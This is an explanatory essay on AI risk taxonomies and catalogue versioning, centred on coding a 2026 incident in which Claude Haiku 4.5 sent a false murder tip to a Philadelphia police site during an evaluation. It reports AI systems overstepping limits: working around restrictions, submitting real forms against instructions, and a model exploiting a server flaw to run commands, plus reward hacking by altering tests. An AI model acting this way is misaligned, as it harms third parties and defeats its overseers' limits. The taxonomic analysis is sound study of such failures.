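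The link can also specify a comparison within a task. For example, a researcher studying working memory might compare how well people remember letters from two places back with how well they recognise a fixed letter. The difference is a better measure than either score alone because it helps separate working memory from seeing the letters and pressing a button, which both versions require.

A catalogue of AI failures could do the same for reward hacking. It might link the concept to a task where a coding agent can raise its score by altering the tests, and compare this with a version where the tests are locked. If another group linked "reward hacking" to a chatbot that flatters its users, readers would see that the two groups were measuring different behaviour. They could then run both evaluations on the same models and check whether the results correlate. Psychologists have done this for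 self-control and found that tasks said to measure it often correlate only weakly.

IBM's software comes closest, because it links risks to benchmarks. Bagehorn and colleagues note that most benchmarks don't map their results to risks. Even a benchmark that is linked to a relevant risk may not measure it well. For example, a test of factual questions is relevant to hallucination, but a model can fail it by refusing to answer.

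AIRO can also record measurements, but its published example shows why it matters what they are attached to. In the extract that Golpayegani and colleagues print from their model of the exam-monitoring system, one risk is inaccuracy for students with darker skin, but the measurements, including the precision of the system's alarms, are attached to the system as a whole. Overall precision could be high even if the system wrongly flagged darker-skinned students far more often than others. Measuring the listed risk would require comparing the two groups' error rates and attaching the result to that risk.

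### When the categories change

Even a well-checked link can become outdated when either catalogue changes. The MIT repository's first version had 23 subdomains, and the team later added a 24th, numbered 7.6, for multi-agent risks. Suppose a company had already linked its category "agents colluding" to 7.1, which covers AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. The link would still work, so the company would get no warning that 7.6 is now a better match.

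A new category also distorts time series. A chart of the repository's versions would show no multi-agent risks until the team created the subdomain, even if older sources had discussed them under other headings. Rechecking the old records against the new category would fix this. Later changes can also be smaller than they look. The share of documents that mention multi-agent risks rose from 5% in April 2025 to 7% in the 2026 version that Slattery and colleagues published, a difference of only about two documents.

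Shares can change a lot even if nobody changes a category or a label. This probably happened when the repository's AI share fell from 51% to 41%. If the original risks kept their codes, coding about 32% of the risks added by April 2025 under AI would be enough to produce that fall. This estimate is rough because it ignores the risks that the team couldn't code. To find out whether authors had changed their minds about what causes AI risks, a researcher could compare documents by publication year, using the same definitions for all.

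In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. An old record labelled only "Defense Evasion" could belong under either new tactic, or both, so an analyst can't divide the old total between them without more information. They can still compare old and new data by merging the two new tactics, as long as they count each attack only once, even if it used both, and check that MITRE didn't move any techniques elsewhere.

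Recording the techniques that each attacker used solves much of this problem, because an analyst can then look up where each technique belongs now. Anthropic's researchers mapped the 832 accounts they studied to individual techniques, so they could recalculate their results for the new tactics. The split also affects ATLAS, whose Defense Evasion tactic effectively matched the old ATT&CK one but is broader than either of the new ones.

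Changing the coder can have similar effects. If the MIT AI Risk Initiative switches the incident tracker to a better model after its June 2026 pilot, it will have to decide whether to recode the roughly 1,600 existing incidents.

Recoding only new incidents would create a break in the series. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year, 30 of which are fraud, and the old model labels 24 of those 30 as fraud while the new model labels all 30. Fraud would appear to rise by a quarter in the year of the switch, even though the actual number had not changed. Such a break could distort trends like the one reported by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025 while the share due to unreliable systems fell.

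Recoding everything would remove that break, but it would change figures that others have already cited. It could also introduce a bias, because a recent model's training data may include a great deal about a famous crash from 2018 and almost nothing about one from last month. The model could then code old incidents with more hindsight than new ones. The team could keep both sets of labels and publish how often they differ in each year. If the trend in fraud looks much the same under both models, the change of model is unlikely to explain it.

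### What version numbers and stable identifiers repair

A version number identifies which definitions and records someone used. Without one, it can be hard to tell whether two figures conflict or just have different dates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative announced version 4 of its repository, with more than 1,700 risks, on a page that also says the repository has over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, which is the count for version 3. The tracker's timeline page mentions 13 categories of harm, while the June 2026 update lists ten. Researchers who cite these data should give the version or, if there isn't one, the download date.

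A stable identifier lets a link survive a change of name or position, provided the maintainers never reuse it for something else. OWASP does reuse its numbers. LLM09 meant "Overreliance" in version 1.1 of its list and "Misinformation" in the 2025 edition, so a link to "LLM09" could refer to either. MIT's 4.2 and 4.3 have the same problem.

MITRE handles changes more carefully. When it replaces an entry in ATT&CK, it marks the old one as *revoked* and names the replacement. In its April 2026 release, for example, it replaced "Default Credentials", a technique for attacking industrial equipment, with a sub-technique of "Insecure Credentials". When MITRE retires an entry without replacing it, it marks the entry as *deprecated*. It also publishes a machine-readable list of changes, so a program can update links to revoked entries and flag links to deprecated ones for a person to review. Links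 are harder to update when an entry is split, because a program can't determine which of two replacements fits an old record.

AIRO's history shows why identifiers and version numbers are both necessary. In 2022 it had 276 classes, and its makers later moved the more specific ones into VAIR. They also changed the start of AIRO's identifiers from "AIRO#" to "airo#". Software treats these as different, so the query printed in the 2022 paper would find nothing in data that uses the new identifiers. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that they revised both ontologies repeatedly during the AI Act negotiations without releasing the intermediate versions, because they wanted their first stable release to match the final law. Anyone who used AIRO in the meantime has to work out from the project's public log which draft they had.

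When legislators removed some uses of AI from the Act's high-risk list, the team kept the corresponding purposes in VAIR. Older records that use those terms therefore still make sense, but a user can't assume that every purpose in VAIR appears in the current law.

A database also needs to keep the original report or trace so that people can code it again, because version numbers and identifiers cannot recover details that nobody recorded.

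## One incident coded under six schemes

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company and the police agree on the main facts, so any difficulty in classifying the case comes mostly from the schemes, or from details that Anthropic hasn't published. The codings below are the author's own and rely only on published accounts.

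### What happened

The model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" in an automated evaluation, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. One was a page about a homicide, hosted on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that collects public tips. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or submitting "anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms.

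At 11:27 p.m. the model sent a message claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

The tip never reached investigators. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), police later found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Officials have not explained why. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, stopped the automated test and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

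Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviours it describes into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Persistence doesn't explain the Philadelphia tip well, because there is no sign that a restriction blocked Claude. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view.

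Anthropic's category for forms groups cases by symptom. Besides the Philadelphia tip, it includes a case in which an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In a third case, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. A more reliable practice form would have helped only in the research model's case. A ban on submitting forms might have prevented the Philadelphia tip, but Haiku 4.5 had much the same instruction in the third case and submitted anyway.

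### MIT's two taxonomies

MIT's Entity field records what a source presents as "the main cause of the risk". Anthropic and the press both present Claude's action as the cause, so the code is AI. Coders have to follow the source's presentation, so a second coder should also choose AI, even though people contributed by running the test on live websites with instructions that allowed form submissions, and changing the test is probably the easiest fix.

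Timing is harder to code. The AI Incident Database (AIID) reproduces MIT's definition of deployment, which is when a product is "being used by end users rather than just by developers". Haiku 4.5 already had outside users, including the MIT team, which had tested it in its June pilot, but only its developer was using it in this evaluation. Post-deployment fits better because the definition refers to the product, not to each use of it. Someone studying failures during testing could fairly object that this code hides the fact that the failure happened in a test. The unreleased research model would get Pre-deployment for very similar behaviour because it had no end users.

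Intent depends on whether the risk is an "expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". The relevant outcome is a false lead in a murder investigation. If Anthropic is right that Claude was only producing example content, that outcome was unexpected and the code is Unintentional. The evidence is weak because it comes from the developer's reading of a transcript that outsiders haven't seen. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that Anthropic also cautions that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives. A coder who treated the invented sighting itself as the outcome could choose Intentional, since Claude wrote as though it were a witness.

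Three subdomains of the Domain Taxonomy are plausible. Subdomain 3.1 covers systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information", which describes the tip closely. Subdomain 7.3, unreliable performance, would suit a coder who thinks Claude failed to recognise that the form was real. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI acting in conflict with human goals. Anthropic didn't want Claude to send the tip, but if that were enough for 7.1, nearly every malfunction would qualify.

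The best choice is 3.1, because the danger was that detectives would believe something false. But the word "inadvertently" makes this code depend on the intent code. If the transcript showed that Claude was trying to deceive the police, both codes would have to change.

### What AIID has recorded

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists the case on its *Police departments* page as Incident 1751, with five reports. AIID's editors normally leave out errors that stay inside testing, but this one reached an outside organisation. They write in their summary that the tip risked misleading investigators, and they list "epistemic integrity" among what was affected, which fits 3.1 better than 7.3.

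The page doesn't display taxonomy codes for any incident, so we can't tell from it whether MIT's software has classified this one. The OECD's monitor has no easily found record of the case. The closest comparison is Incident 1499, from May 2026, which concerns a law firm's use of Claude and alleged harm to the integrity of the courts. The AI Incident Database shows that MIT's software coded it as 3.1.

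The software would probably also code the Philadelphia case as Post-deployment. AIID has MIT timing codes for 988 incidents: 958 are Post-deployment, 22 are Pre-deployment and 8 are Other. The software coded intent as Other just 12 times. Human coders used Other far more often for MIT's published risks, so a cautious person might use it for both fields here, where the software would probably assign more definite codes.

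### Harm under CSET's taxonomy

CSET's definition of AI harm requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and a harm event or harm issue. The link is unusually clear in this incident because Claude wrote and sent the tip. It is less clear whether harm occurred, nearly occurred or was only possible.

The incident does not count as a tangible harm event because there is no report of injury, property damage or financial loss. Police staff presumably spent time tracing the submission, but they did so because Anthropic told them about it, not because they believed it.

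"Harm issue" is a better code for this case than "near-miss." Even without the spam label, a detective would have had to read a vague, anonymous message, take it seriously, and then spend time on it or suspect the wrong person before anyone suffered. But a coder who counted a few wasted hours of police work as a financial loss would have a good argument for near-miss, since the spam label may have been all that prevented that loss.

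CSET also tracks some intangible harms, including detrimental content such as misinformation. The tip was false, but apparently nobody read it until after Anthropic reported it. CSET has no near-miss or issue level for intangible harm, so the coder has to decide whether unread misinformation counts. The code here is no, with low confidence. The victim's family might be distressed to learn of the tip, but the police have not said which case it concerned, and CSET doesn't track psychological harm.

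Two of CSET's other fields are easy to code. The event was a test, and the system operated at Level 1 autonomy, meaning it ran without simultaneous human oversight, and Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the submission.

### A known outcome with only potential causes

Under Goals, Methods and Failures, the taxonomy of technical causes, the system's goal (carrying out tasks on web pages) and technology (a large language model) are both known. "Misinformation generation hazard" could also be coded as a known failure, but it only restates the outcome.

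The more useful explanations are only possibilities. The instructions may have been too permissive, or Claude may have treated a real form as a place for sample text. Training may also have contributed. Anthropic says it is fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions, but it hasn't linked those environments to this tip.

Anthropic could test some of these explanations by rerunning the task on an offline copy of the page. It could add a ban on submitting forms in one set of runs and a notice that the form is real in another. If only the ban stopped Claude from submitting the form, the problem would probably be permission. If the notice worked just as well, Claude had probably misunderstood the setting.

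It would also help to know how often this happens. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company's report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected. If Claude sent invented messages through most of the forms it found, the instructions would be the likely cause. If it did so once in thousands of runs, an explanation would have to account for what was unusual about this page or this run.

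### No adversary and no trace

ATLAS doesn't cover this case because it includes only attacks by an adversary, and nobody attacked Claude or used it to attack the police. The case would still fall outside ATLAS if Claude were treated as the adversary, because Claude used a public form as any visitor could, and the police found no sign of unauthorised access.

Attack techniques would be more useful for another case Anthropic disclosed. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when it got an error. It found a script that would return any file on the server, used that access to read the script's source code, discovered a flaw that let it run commands, and finished its calculation that way. A coder could label several of these steps with security teams' terms for intrusions, but would still have no human attacker to record.

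MAST, the taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, requires a trace. Anthropic has the transcript, but says it gives less detail about its cases to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems and because those organisations asked it to. MAST is also an awkward fit because the published accounts mention only one agent.

If Anthropic released the transcript, a coder could check it for two failure modes. Mode 1.1, disobeying the task specification, would apply if a false murder tip counts as "destructive" under the instructions. Mode 2.6, a mismatch between reasoning and action, would apply if Claude had reasoned that it should only draft an example and then sent it. A coder could already assign 1.1 to the case in which Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, because the published account shows that it broke an instruction.

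### The chain in AIRO

AIRO, the ontology that connects risks to their sources and effects, can represent most of the case:

| Part of the chain | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Live web access during the test | Known |
| Risk source | Whatever led Claude to invent and submit the tip | Blank |
| Risk | An agent submits invented information to a real service | Occurred |
| Consequence | A false tip enters the police site's records | Occurred |
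| Impact | Detectives waste time or suspect an innocent person | Did not occur, as far as anyone has reported |
| Control | The site's handling of spam | Worked, for unknown reasons |

The record should include live web access because the tip couldn't have reached the police without it. But web access doesn't explain the tip, since many runs presumably had the same access and did nothing similar. The second source should stay blank until there is evidence for it.

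The control is the most useful entry because it would let a user search for cases in which the developer's own safeguards failed and somebody else's stopped the harm. The other codings leave that out. The record would still need a caution that the blank contact fields might have triggered the spam label, and that a tip with a made-up name and phone number might have got through.

Anthropic has since added its own controls. It has cut live internet access from all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. When Anthropic tested the new measures, they blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these cases, so the test provides little evidence about whether the measures would catch new ones.

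### The codings side by side

| Scheme and field | Code | Confidence | Missing evidence or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT: entity | AI | High | None |
| MIT: timing | Post-deployment | Low | A rule for tests of released models |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Low | The transcript, and tests of why Claude did it |
| MIT: subdomain | 3.1, false or misleading information | Medium | A rule for choosing between a false output and the malfunction behind it |
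| CSET: tangible harm | Harm issue | Medium | Why the site marked the tip as spam, and how police treat anonymous tips |
| CSET: intangible harm | No | Low | A rule for misinformation that nobody read |
| Goals, Methods and Failures: cause | Potential only | High | Reruns with different instructions, and the rate of similar submissions |
| ATLAS | Out of scope | High | None |
| MAST | Not coded | High | The trace |
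| AIRO | Chain stated, with one source blank | Medium | The cause of the submission |

A second coder would be most likely to disagree on the MIT subdomain, since 7.3 is easy to defend and is more common in AIID than 3.1 (253 incidents to 105). The next most likely disagreement would probably be over timing, followed by CSET's choice between a near-miss and a harm issue. MIT could settle the timing question by adding a sentence to its definition, and the transcript might settle the question of intent. Neither would settle the subdomain, because the tip was both false information and a malfunction, and the coder can record only one.
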